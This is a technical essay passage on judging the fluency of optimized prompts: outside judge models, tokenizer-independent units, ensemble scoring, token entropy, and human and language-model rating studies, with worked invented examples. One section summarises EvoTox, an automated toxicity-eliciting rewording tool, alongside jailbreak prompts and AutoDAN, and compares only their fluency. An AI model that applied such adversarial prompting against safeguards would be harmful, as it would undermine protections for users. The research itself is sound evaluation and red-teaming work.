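Researchers who steer models towards a concept use outside judges for a similar reason. Steering may change the probabilities a model assigns to text, so *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* measured perplexity with OLMo2-13B, which none of the steering methods had altered.

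The search now selects for the outside judge's errors instead of the studied model's. In the earlier invented example, a prompt scored 3 nats below the average, and about half a nat of that gap came from the studied model's errors. An outside judge with errors of the same size would give the same result. If both models make the same error, changing the judge does not help.

Repetition is the clearest case of a shared error. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a text generator that ignores every token whose probability falls below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off steadily lowered the text's perplexity under GPT2-large from about 90, but at the highest setting the text was repetitive and barely readable. One sample begins "A vehicle is in the side of vehicle of". The paper uses a larger and newer judge, Gemma 2 9B, but notes that this model has the same fault to some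 extent. A search with an outside judge therefore still needs some check on repetition.

### Matching tokenizers

At each position in the prompt, EPO's gradient has one entry for each token in the studied model's vocabulary. An outside judge's gradient has one entry for each token in the judge's own vocabulary. The program can add the two gradients only if the vocabularies match, because otherwise their entries don't correspond. Entry 5,000 might stand for "roof" in one model and "ing" in the other, and the judge might divide the prompt into tokens at different places.

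A judge with a different tokenizer can still rank candidate prompts. The program turns each candidate back into text, splits the text with the judge's tokenizer and computes a score. But the judge doesn't affect the shortlist of replacement tokens, so unless it also rewrites text, it can only rank candidates that something else proposed.

Models from the same family often share a tokenizer, so the easiest outside judge to use is another model from the studied model's family. These models also tend to share training data, and therefore errors. A smaller Pythia model could supply gradients for a prompt search on Pythia-12B, but it would be a weak check on Pythia-12B's errors.

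Different tokenizers also make perplexities incomparable. Two judges could give the earlier sentence "the cost of the repairs to the roof of the house." the same probability, $e^{-44.4}$, but different perplexities, because one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 15.

| Tokens | Total (nats) | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.4 | 3.70 | 40 | 1.31 |
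| 15 | 44.4 | 2.96 | 19 | 1.31 |

The judges agree completely about the sentence, but one perplexity is twice the other. The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{total nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of characters}} = \frac{44.4}{0.693 \times 49} \approx 1.31.$$

Bytes work equally well and avoid arguments about what counts as one character.

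A per-token cut-off also needs converting when the judge splits the prompt into a different number of tokens. Thompson and colleagues use a limit of 6 nats per token, which allows a 12-token prompt 72 nats in total. If the judge splits the same prompt into 15 tokens, the equivalent limit is 4.8 nats per token. Measuring a new limit by scoring ordinary snippets with the new judge would be safer still.

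Bits per character is a good unit for reporting scores but a poor search objective. EPO fixes the number of tokens, so a search could improve this score by choosing longer tokens. Dividing the judge's total surprisal by its own token count creates a different problem. If the judge splits a rare surname into five tokens with surprisals of 12, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, the name adds 14 nats to the total but averages only 2.8 per token, so it could lower the average for the whole prompt. A search can avoid both problems by dividing the judge's total by the studied model's token count, which is fixed at 12 tokens.

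Perplexity also depends on whether the scoring program counts the first token. Some programs put a start marker before the text and count the first token, while others start counting at the second. In the earlier invented example, with losses of 9, 7, 5 and 4 nats on the opening tokens and 2.5 on each later one, leaving out the first token lowers the perplexity of a twelve-token prompt from 43 to 26. In a document of a thousand tokens, leaving it out would barely change the perplexity.

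### Which model to choose

Thompson and colleagues remark that larger judges gave more understandable prompts, but they give no numbers, name no models and do not describe how they assessed understanding. The remark is an informal observation by people who had looked at many prompts. They also say that if they were starting again, they would consider smaller and more capable models than Pythia-12B, so a judge's size may matter less than its capability.

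*Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* argues that a judge should be clearly more capable than the model whose text it scores, since otherwise it is a poor stand-in for the true distribution of language. That argument applies to text sampled from a model. In a feature search, an optimizer produces the text, and over 76,800 trials it may find text that even a very capable judge scores wrongly.

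Research on reading gives a reason to doubt that a larger model is always a better judge. Researchers record how long people take to read each word and test how well a model's surprisal predicts those times. Early work found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examines the opposite pattern among larger models, where lower perplexity goes with worse predictions. It also cites evidence that GPT-2's surprisal fails to predict how much readers slow down at the main verb of a deeply embedded sentence.

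Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards, and then diverged from human expectations. Models that were too small also fitted poorly. Oh and Schuler conclude that surprisal from large models fits worse mainly because those models are trained on so much data. One plausible mechanism is that a model trained on thousands of copies of a licence notice predicts it far better than any human reader could.

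These results concern the effort of reading ordinary text, and none of the readers saw an optimized prompt. Results on acceptability ratings tend to favor larger models instead. Tjuatja and colleagues found that larger models' scores were less distorted by sentence length and word frequency. So the best model size may depend on whether the researcher wants to predict how easily people read a prompt or how acceptable they find it as a sentence. Pythia's developers released copies of their models saved at many points in training, so a researcher could run the same search twice, once with an early copy as judge and once with a late copy, and ask people which prompts read better.

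The judge's training text matters as much as its size. Diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once, are usually trained on OpenWebText and judged by GPT2-large in research. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that OpenWebText is a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, so GPT2-large is a reasonable proxy for OpenWebText.

The same judge model can give very different perplexities to human-written text from different collections. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports that GPT2-large assigns a perplexity of 17.1 to OpenWebText documents and 56.9 to passages from LM1B, a collection of news sentences. The LM1B passages are an eighth as long, and their sentences are shuffled, so one sentence is little help in predicting the next. The higher perplexity therefore doesn't show that the news sentences are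 badly written.

For a feature search, the judge's training text should depend on what "natural" means. If it means close to the studied model's training data, the judge should be trained on the same data in a separate run. If it means likely to occur in use, a judge trained on real user messages would suit better.

A similar question is whether to use a base model or a chat-tuned model as the judge. A base model is trained to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how often text occurs. Chat tuning shifts those probabilities towards the replies developers want. It usually trains the model on the assistant's side of a conversation, so a chat model is not necessarily a better judge of what users type. A base model seems the safer default for perplexity, although the question is open for optimized prompts. A researcher could settle it for a given pair of models by scoring the same finished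 prompts with both and comparing the scores with human ratings.

### Several judges at once

Using several judges makes it harder to profit from an error in any one of them. The simplest method is to average their cross-entropies. For $K$ judges that share a tokenizer,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H_k(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\ln \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(t)\right)^{1/K}$$

so averaging cross-entropies is the same as taking the geometric mean of the judges' probabilities. If the tokenizers differ, the program can average the totals in nats instead.

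Averaging the probabilities that several judges assign to a string would let one mistaken judge pass it. Suppose one judge gives a twelve-token string 1 nat per token and two others give it about 6. The arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is almost exactly a third of the highest one, which corresponds to 1.09 nats per token. The geometric mean gives about 4.3 nats per token.

Averaging also shrinks the part of the score that comes from the judges' errors if those errors are independent, but it does not shrink errors that all the judges share. For the prompt 3 nats below the average, independent errors of the same size as before account for 0.51 nats with one judge and 0.19 with three.

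A stricter method takes the highest cross-entropy that any judge gives. The table compares the two methods and the median on four strings. All scores are invented and are in nats per token. A string passes if it scores 4.5 or less.

| String | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average | Worst | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary English sentence | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
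| Nonsense that exploits an error in judge A | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| A good French sentence, when judge C has seen little French | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| "velvet engine Tuesday" × 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Averaging the scores passes the nonsense because judge A's error is large enough to outweigh the other two scores. Using the worst score rejects the nonsense but also rejects the French sentence, because one judge that handles French poorly is enough to reject it. The median gets both right, though it would fail if two judges made the same error. All three methods pass the repetitive string.

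In *FLRT*, a study of adversarial prompts, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that strings optimized for low perplexity under one model often read as nonsense, and that averaging perplexity over two or three models made such strings much harder to find.

If one judge is a poorer model than the others, it will give the highest cross-entropy to nearly everything, so the worst score will almost always come from that judge. Researchers can prevent this by first measuring each judge's cross-entropy on ordinary snippets, then expressing its scores as standard deviations from its mean on those snippets.

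A search could save time by using the studied model to select the best 32 of the 256 candidates at each step and sending only those to the outside judges. Each judge would then score 9,600 prompts per run instead of 76,800.

### Comparing two models' scores

Another option is to score a prompt by the ratio of two models' probabilities for it, or equivalently by the difference between their cross-entropies. SLOR does this, but its second model uses only token frequencies, so it cannot predict copied text.

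A small neural model can predict copied text. The difference in cross-entropy between a small and a large judge, $H_{\text{small}} - H_{\text{large}}$, measures how much better the large model predicts the text because of what it has learned and the small one has not. Some invented scores, in nats per token, show where this difference is useful.

| Text | Large judge | Small judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
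| "velvet engine Tuesday" × 4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "the cost of the repairs…" | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Random tokens | 11.0 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| A notice that only the large judge has memorized | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The sentence now scores better than the repetitive string, even though the string's cross-entropy is 1.8 nats lower, but the memorized notice scores better than both. A search that maximized this difference would favor text that the large model has memorized or that the small one happens to predict poorly. The difference is therefore better as a filter on finished prompts than as an objective.

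Franca and Tong use a ratio to compare whole collections of text. They fit one compression program to human text and another to generated text, and then score held-out samples with both. For a set $B_G$ of generated texts, the mismatch is

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in B_G} \log_2 \dfrac{q_G(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{total bytes in } B_G}$$

where $q_G(x)$ and $q_P(x)$ are the probabilities from the programs fitted to generated and human text. The result is the number of extra bits per byte needed to compress the generated text with the program fitted to human text. They average it with the same quantity computed on human text. Because both programs score every sample, most of the effect of a text simply being easy to compress cancels out. The programs look back at most two and a half bytes, though, so a good result means that the local spelling patterns match, and it leaves grammar largely untested.

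This method could show how a large set of optimized prompts differs from Pile snippets, but it needs a lot of text. Franca and Tong fitted each program to 512 documents, while sixty EPO runs yield at most 480 prompts of twelve tokens each.

### The judge in the search and the judge in the report

A researcher can use one model to score candidates during a search and another to report how fluent the results are. Papers often give a perplexity without drawing attention to this choice, but what the number means depends on whether the two models are the same.

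| | Studied model reports | Outside model reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Studied model guides the search** | Shows how well the search met its own objective, and overstates fluency | Shows how much of that fluency holds up under another model |
| **Outside model guides the search** | Shows whether the prompts are ordinary text for the studied model | A fair test only if the reporting model is not the one that guided the search |

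The published EPO scores belong in the top left cell because Pythia-12B filled both roles. Using an outside model for both roles would not make the scores independent, because the search would have had the same 76,800 chances to exploit that model's errors.

A held-out judge is one that took no part in the search. It can stop being held out if the researcher uses it to choose which prompts to show. Suppose eight finished prompts are equally fluent and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The prompt with the best score will, on average, look about 0.7 nats more fluent than it is. A researcher who filters with one outside model should report scores from another, or the first model's scores for all the prompts.

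A held-out judge also needs to make different errors from the search judge. A sibling model trained on the same data would share many of the errors that the search has exploited. A model from another developer, with different data and a different tokenizer, is a stronger test. The different tokenizer is not a problem because scoring finished prompts requires no gradients.

### The fixed judge in diffusion research

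Research on diffusion language models relies on one outside judge, GPT2-large. Calculating the probability that a diffusion model gives a text is usually impractical, so researchers generate samples and measure their perplexity under GPT2-large, which *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) calls a "fixed external evaluator". Using the same judge lets researchers compare results across papers, but it also means they can all exploit the same errors, even unintentionally.

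Papers usually report token entropy next to the perplexity. For each sample, the program counts how often every token occurs and computes

$$H_{\text{tok}} = -\sum_{v} \hat{p}(v) \ln \hat{p}(v)$$

where $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of the sample's tokens that are token $v$. A sample that repeats a few words has low token entropy, so the number warns readers about low perplexity that comes from repetition.

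There is also a theoretical reason to report it. If $G$ is the distribution of texts that the generator produces and $R$ is the judge's distribution, then

$$H(G, R) = H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, R).$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, whose exponential is the reported perplexity. On the right, $H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator's output, which measures its variety, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's distribution is from the judge's. A generator can lower its perplexity by moving closer to the judge's distribution or by producing less varied text. Pynadath and colleagues point out that if the distance stays the same, reducing the entropy by $\delta$ nats per token divides the perplexity by $e^{\delta}$, so a reduction of 0.3 nats would cut perplexity by 26%. In their comparison, small changes in sampling settings reversed the ranking of three methods, although all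 the token entropies looked reasonable. They recommend plotting perplexity against entropy over a range of settings and comparing methods at the same entropy. EPO similarly reports a frontier instead of a single prompt.

Token entropy is only a rough substitute for $H(G)$, because it ignores word order and differences between samples. Franca and Tong exploited both weaknesses with a generator that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Every sample is identical and meaningless. Its perplexity under GPT2-large is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of human text, and its token entropy of 5.93 is higher than human text's 5.48. Shorter lists had even lower perplexities, from 4.73 to 7.14, at token entropies typical of trained models. Each sample has 1,024 tokens, so a shorter list repeats more often, and GPT2-large can predict the later copies.

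*Open CDLM* (2026) proves more generally that, for any way of sampling from a finite collection of texts of equal length, some generator that uses at most three of those texts has exactly the same perplexity and average token entropy. This is because each text is a point on a plane, with its cross-entropy on one axis and its token entropy on the other, and any weighted average of points on a plane is also a weighted average of at most three of them.

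Among the trained OpenWebText models that Franca and Tong tested, CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity, 19.3, but ranked last on average across six measures of similarity to human text. Its samples had become too similar to one another. In *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026) changed how early a generator could begin revising its earlier words. They scored the results with GPT2-large and used a second model, Qwen3-32B, to compare each sample with one generated without revision.

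| Revision begins | Perplexity under GPT2-large | Preference score from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.1 | |
| Near the end | 32.7 | 51.5% |
| Halfway | 27.5 | 62.0% |
| Near the start | 12.2 | 53.3% |

The two judges agree down to a perplexity of 27.5. The much larger drop to 12.2 coincides with a lower preference score, more repetition and a 15% fall in token entropy. Someone choosing a setting by perplexity alone would have missed the one Qwen preferred.

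Scoring with a different model does not always change the conclusion. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) rescored its samples with two Qwen2.5 models, which differ from GPT-2 in developer, training data and tokenizer. Its main systems ranked the same relative to the diffusion models it compared them with. *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that GPT2-large gives high probability to repeated tokens, and also reports scores from Llama 3.1 8B.

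Token entropy works less well on such short texts. The entropy of a twelve-token prompt cannot exceed $\ln 12$, or 2.48 nats. The "velvet engine Tuesday" prompt scores 1.10 and the sentence about the roof scores 1.91, so the measure separates them. But twelve different tokens in random order would score 2.48, higher than the ordinary sentence.

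## Human raters and language-model graders

People can immediately tell that twelve words in random order are not a sentence, but token entropy does not detect this. An EPO run produces far too many candidates for anyone to read, so people can judge only the finished prompts. At ten seconds per prompt, five people could each rate all 480 prompts from sixty runs in under seven hours of work in total.

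Ratings like these can be used to check how well an automatic score tracks readability, set a cut-off for that score, and remove bad prompts before anyone interprets them. The search still has to use the automatic score, so its results depend heavily on how closely that score agrees with the ratings.

### The ContextBench ratings

Graham and colleagues asked five annotators to rate 80 sentences from their story task, twenty each from EPO, the variant assisted by GPT-4o, the variant that uses LLaDA to fill gaps, and GPT-4o alone. The scale ran from 0 (completely unnatural or incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural and fluent), and the annotators used the full range.

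The annotators agreed closely. Their average ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.95, which means that about 95% of the variation in those averages reflects differences between sentences and the rest reflects differences between annotators. An average of five people is more reliable than one person. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average over $k$ raters, the reliability of a single rater is

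$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.95}{5 - 4 \times 0.95} \approx 0.79,$$

which is still high.

The average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. Spearman's measure compares two rankings of the same items. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

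The ratings are noisy enough that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.97, so cross-entropy did almost as well as any measure could on these 80 sentences.

Graham and colleagues credit 20 sentences in the sample to the LLaDA variant, but they say in their main text that they left this variant out of the story task because it needs an activation for each token. It is unclear how they produced the 20 sentences.

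### How pooling raises a correlation

The methods in the sample differ greatly in quality. On the story task, 95% of GPT-4o's sentences scored between 3 and 9 nats, compared with 76% for EPO with GPT-4o's help and 40% for plain EPO. One of EPO's sentences reads "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Almost any score would rank GPT-4o's prose above that, so a high correlation over the whole pool may reflect little more than the large differences between methods.

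Here is an invented example with two methods and four sentences from each.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: cross-entropy (nats) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Method A: average rating | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Method B: cross-entropy (nats) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Method B: average rating | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Within each method, the squared rank differences add up to 10, so the correlation is zero, and cross-entropy doesn't help to choose between two sentences from the same method. But across all eight sentences the correlation is 0.76, because every sentence from method A scores better than every sentence from method B on both measures.

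The effect gets stronger with more methods. With four methods, 20 sentences from each, no overlap between methods and no correlation within any method, the formula gives 0.94, the same as the published figure.

Cross-entropy must have tracked the ratings to some extent within the real methods, because their scores overlap too much for differences between methods to produce the 0.94 alone. The GPT-4o-assisted variant, for example, averaged 8.46 nats on stories with a standard deviation of 2.23. The published figure doesn't show how closely cross-entropy tracked the ratings within methods. That is the relevant number for a feature search, because at each step EPO compares prompts that differ from their parents by one token. Anyone with the 80 ratings could calculate it.

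### Stories and SAE prompts

The search starts from a sensible English sentence for stories, but from a random 36-token string of web text for SAE latents. The latents in *ContextBench* include ones for German, Danish, emojis, code and capital letters. A fluency rating is hard to interpret for a prompt full of opening braces.

Some of the latents respond to repetition, which is where cross-entropy and human judgment disagree most. If someone added eight strings that repeat a phrase like "velvet engine Tuesday" to the 80 story sentences, and all eight had the lowest cross-entropies and the lowest ratings in the set, the correlation would fall from 0.94 to about 0.46. The figure therefore depends heavily on how many repetitive strings are in the sample. The story sentences probably contained few. Graham and colleagues don't say whether they drew the sentences from the range of 3 to 9 nats,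 but if they did, the lower limit would have removed most of those few.

### Weaker correlations for single sentences

Kann and colleagues pooled sentences that four systems had shortened, and three to five people rated each sentence from 1 to 3. Across all four systems, the correlation between ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.403 with a word-based model and 0.413 with a model based on pieces of words. Within a single system, it ranged from 0.124 to 0.357. They attribute the drop to the similar quality of sentences from the same system.

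Kanumolu, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Approach to Evaluate Sentence-Level Fluency*, tested SLOR, the score that corrects cross-entropy for word frequency, on 500 sentences in each of several Indian languages. Its correlations with human scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.55 across four Dravidian languages. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found GPT-2's perplexity nearly useless for judging the fluency of sentences that models had rewritten to change their sentiment or remove toxic wording.

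| Study | Text | Automatic score | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Story sentences, four methods pooled | Cross-entropy | 0.94 (Spearman) |
| Kann and colleagues | Shortened sentences, four systems pooled | Cross-entropy | 0.40 to 0.41 (Pearson) |
| Kann and colleagues | The same, one system at a time | Cross-entropy | 0.12 to 0.36 (Pearson) |
| Kanumolu and colleagues | Sentences in four Dravidian languages | SLOR | 0.02 to 0.55 (Pearson) |
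| Mukherjee and colleagues | English sentences with changed sentiment | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 (Spearman) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | English sentences with toxicity removed | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.00 (Spearman) |

The top row is so much higher partly because of the range of quality. Three of the four systems that Kann and colleagues studied had average ratings between 1.30 and 1.51, so pooling them added little spread. Most of the rewritten sentences came from chat models such as GPT-3.5, which seldom write anything ungrammatical. When nearly all the text is about equally fluent, differences in perplexity come mostly from topic and style.

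A narrow range of fluency can't fully explain the weak correlations. Kanumolu and colleagues inserted errors so that their sentences would cover every level of the scale, and the correlations were still weak. However, they used a different score and probably had less training text for the languages they studied than exists for English.

Noisy ratings also lower a correlation. The raters in the study of shortened sentences agreed at only 0.337, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If that were the reliability of one rater, the average of four raters would have a reliability of 0.67, and a perfect score could correlate with that average at up to about 0.82. The observed correlation of 0.40 is far lower, so noise explains only part of the gap.

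The type of correlation makes a smaller difference. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so taking the exponential of one set changes the result. The word-based model's perplexity has a Pearson correlation of 0.325, compared with 0.403 for its cross-entropy. Spearman's correlation would be the same for both, because they rank every sentence in the same order.

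The figure of 0.94 describes one mixed set of story sentences, and the within-system figures are a better guide to choosing between similar prompts.

### A 5-gram judge and 81 readers

In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) scored a set of prompts with an outside model and showed people samples from the same set. Their tool, EvoTox, has a language model repeatedly reword a question and keeps the most effective version. They compared its prompts with unedited questions, collected jailbreak prompts (text meant to get round a chatbot's safety training) and the output of AutoDAN.

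Corbo and colleagues measured fluency with a separate 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, trained on English novels. They chose it because large models are trained on a mixture of languages, slang and code, which can make their perplexity a less accurate measure of English. A plain 5-gram model is also useful for feature searches because it relies on counts from its training text and doesn't adapt to the prompt, so it assigns the fourth "velvet engine Tuesday" about the same probability as the second. But it can't check grammar across more than five words, and novels are a poor guide to code or chat messages.

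For the human comparison, 81 people from the researchers' networks answered 60 questions, ten for each pair of methods. Each question asked which of two prompts was easier and clearer to read. Answers were scored from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and a positive average in the table below means that raters found prompts from the first method named more fluent. The last column shows how much raters agreed when "slightly more fluent" and "much more fluent" are counted as the same answer.

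| Comparison | Average preference | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited questions against EvoTox | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Unedited questions against jailbreaks | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Unedited questions against AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| EvoTox against jailbreaks | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| EvoTox against AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Jailbreaks against AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.48 |

EvoTox was more fluent than both attacks by perplexity and by the readers' ratings. Its perplexity was well below that of either attack and close to that of the unedited questions. The perplexity gap between EvoTox and AutoDAN was large, but the readers' preference for EvoTox was only 0.13, about a quarter of the step for "slightly more fluent", and the readers agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance.

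The preferences are also slightly inconsistent. EvoTox beat jailbreaks by much more than it beat AutoDAN, which suggests that AutoDAN's prompts read better than jailbreaks. But when readers compared those two directly, they very slightly preferred the jailbreaks, though the difference was not significant. With only ten questions per pair, the particular prompts probably affect the results a good deal, and adding more readers would not reduce that effect.

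### Language-model graders

A language-model grader is a chat model instructed to judge a text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* used OLMo2-32B-IT to score fluency as 0, 1 or 2. The researchers also scored about 1,200 of the same texts, using the same instructions and without knowing which method had produced each one. Their scores matched the grader's on 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and differed by two on 15. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.62. On 30 texts that all the researchers rated, their agreement with each other averaged 0.82 across the qualities they scored.

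A language-model grader's agreement with people depends on the model and on how the question is asked. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked graders whether English sentences had changed sentiment as intended, GPT-4's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with people's, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B's had one of only 0.16. Asking Llama for a yes or no instead of a rating raised its correlation to 0.49. GPT-4's fluency ratings agreed with people's relatively well on the sentiment task and less well on detoxified text.

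A grader can also be asked to pick the odd one out. For one of the hidden-trigger tasks in *ContextBench*, GPT-4o was given three genuine triggers and one optimized prompt, all cut to the same length, and identified the optimized one every time. This is a stricter test than a rating, but the grader might succeed by noticing a difference in topic. The test therefore measures resemblance to the genuine triggers rather than fluency alone.

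Good language-model graders need a lot of compute. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* reports that the scores are reliable only with very large models. A call to GPT-4o for rewriting prompts took Graham and colleagues 6.8 seconds, which gives a rough idea of the time involved. At that rate, grading 76,800 candidates one after another would take six days, and grading 480 finished prompts would take 54 minutes. A grader that returns a single digit should be faster, and calls can run in parallel, but graders are still much better suited to finished prompts than to candidates.

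The same study found a substitute for the grader that takes very little computation. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with the grader's fluency scores, while perplexity had none. This is again a correlation between pooled averages, one for each of 48 combinations of model and method, and the main failure in that data was repetition. The ratio would do badly on gibberish, since twelve unrelated words score 1, compared with 0.64 for the sentence about the roof and 0.25 for the "velvet engine Tuesday" prompt.

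### When a grader is perplexity again

The studies of self-preference described earlier suggest that language-model graders tend to favor text that is more predictable to them, but the studies differ on how strong this tendency is. The correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 in *Fairness or Fluency?* would mean that perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. A grader's preferences therefore usually depend on more than perplexity, but are not entirely independent of it.

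Grading with a language model can be equivalent to measuring perplexity, depending on how the researcher obtains the verdict. Instead of asking for a rating, some programs put an instruction such as "Here is a fluent sentence:" before the text and use the probability that the model then gives the text. This is cross-entropy with a few extra words of context, so repetitive text and memorized notices will still score well.

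A language-model grader is a weak check on fluency if it helped write the prompts. For example, GPT-4o would be a poor grader for the variant of EPO in which GPT-4o rewrites the candidates, because it would be judging its own wording. A grader from the same family as the studied model is also a weak check.

One test is whether the grader agrees with people once cross-entropy is held fixed. Let $r_{gh}$ be the correlation between grader and human ratings, and let $r_{gc}$ and $r_{hc}$ be the correlations of each with negative cross-entropy. The partial correlation is

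$$r_{gh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{gh} - r_{gc}\,r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gc}^2)(1-r_{hc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. If both have a correlation of 0.8 with negative cross-entropy, their partial correlation controlling for cross-entropy is only 0.17, and the grader adds little to the score the researcher already had. If the correlations with negative cross-entropy are 0.3 for the grader and 0.5 for the human ratings, the partial correlation is 0.67, and the grader measures something that cross-entropy misses.

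A few trick items can test the grader more quickly. It should mark down a repeated phrase and a licence notice containing one absurd word, and it should score the sentences about France and Tuvalu equally.

### Designing a rating study

A rating study of optimized prompts should use prompts from real feature searches at all levels of cross-entropy, including prompts that a filter would reject. It also needs corpus snippets of the same length, cut off in the same places, because a twelve-token fragment looks odd even when a person wrote it. The study should include known numbers of repetitive strings, stock phrases and good sentences about rare topics, with separate results for each, so that their share of the sample doesn't determine the overall figure.

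Twenty prompts per method are too few to measure agreement within a method. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 prompts, and about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. Five raters spending ten seconds per text would need about seven hours in total to rate 100 prompts from each of three search methods, 100 corpus snippets and 100 test items.

The raters should not be the researchers, and should not know where a text came from. Those rating prompts in German or in code should be able to read them. Because "natural" can mean several things, researchers should ask separately whether the text is easy to read, whether someone might plausibly send it to a chatbot, and whether it could come from a real document. Raters find it hard to keep such qualities apart without help. Kann and colleagues found shortened sentences that one rater gave the top score for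 fluency and the bottom score for content, while another did the reverse.

The report should give the reliability of a single rater and the correlation within each method, for the studied model's cross-entropy and for at least one held-out judge. To set a cut-off, researchers also need error rates, meaning how many prompts below 6 nats people reject as unreadable and how many above 6 nats they accept. They should choose the cut-off on half the prompts and measure the error rates on the other half, because a cut-off fitted to a set of ratings will look better on those ratings than on new ones.

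## How the choice of judge changes what the search finds

Thompson and colleagues published fourteen optimized prompts for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Nine of them are below, in order of cross-entropy.

| Cross-entropy (nats) | Activation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.48 | 7.34 | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example |
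| 3.81 | 6.71 | priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if |
| 4.95 | 6.52 | Jenni Maree, use the percent (so if |
| 6.85 | 8.06 | Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, |
| 7.25 | 8.85 | arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example |
| 7.68 | 10.13 | Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example |
| 8.02 | 7.43 | Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. |
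| 8.16 | 10.16 | following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example, |
| 9.66 | 7.64 | active serum \*H or Enlishley reported alterations (\* ejemplo |

The first prompt is nearly ordinary English. It is evidence that the neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, which is probably its usual role. Nobody would write "example f.ie.", so that prompt is weak evidence about normal use, but it may help explain the mechanism. Thompson and colleagues think it most likely exploits circuitry that responds to "example" and to "i.e.", and suggest that including several such phrases increases the activation. The two prompts don't establish this increase, since their activations differ by only 0.09. A researcher could test the idea by deleting "f.ie." and measuring the activation again.

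A limit of 6 nats would keep seven of the fourteen prompts. It would remove "example f.ie." and one of the two misspellings. It would also remove the only Spanish word, "ejemplo", which is the evidence that the neuron responds to more than one language. Even a limit of 9 nats would remove the Spanish prompt. The word is common, but the search put it at the end of a jumble of English, where the judge gave it a very low probability. Someone who suspected that the neuron responds to Spanish too could test this with a fluent Spanish sentence containing "por ejemplo".

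The 6-nat limit would also hide evidence about how context affects the neuron. The two strongest prompts both end in an ordinary phrase. One ends in "(so for example", almost the same words as the first prompt, yet its activation is 2.8 higher. The bracket or the odd text before it must account for the difference. Three of the fourteen prompts contain "percent" or "percentage", so the neuron may respond more strongly in text about quantities. This is a guess from very few prompts, but a corpus search could test it, and a researcher who saw only the fluent prompts would have less reason to run one.

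### One cut-off, six neurons

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons and highlighted the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100. They published the rest of each frontier too, so readers can apply a different limit. The table shows the strongest prompts under their 6-nat yardstick, a perplexity of 403, and with no limit.

| Neuron | Best activation, perplexity under 100 | Best activation, perplexity under 403 | Best activation, no limit |
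|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 |
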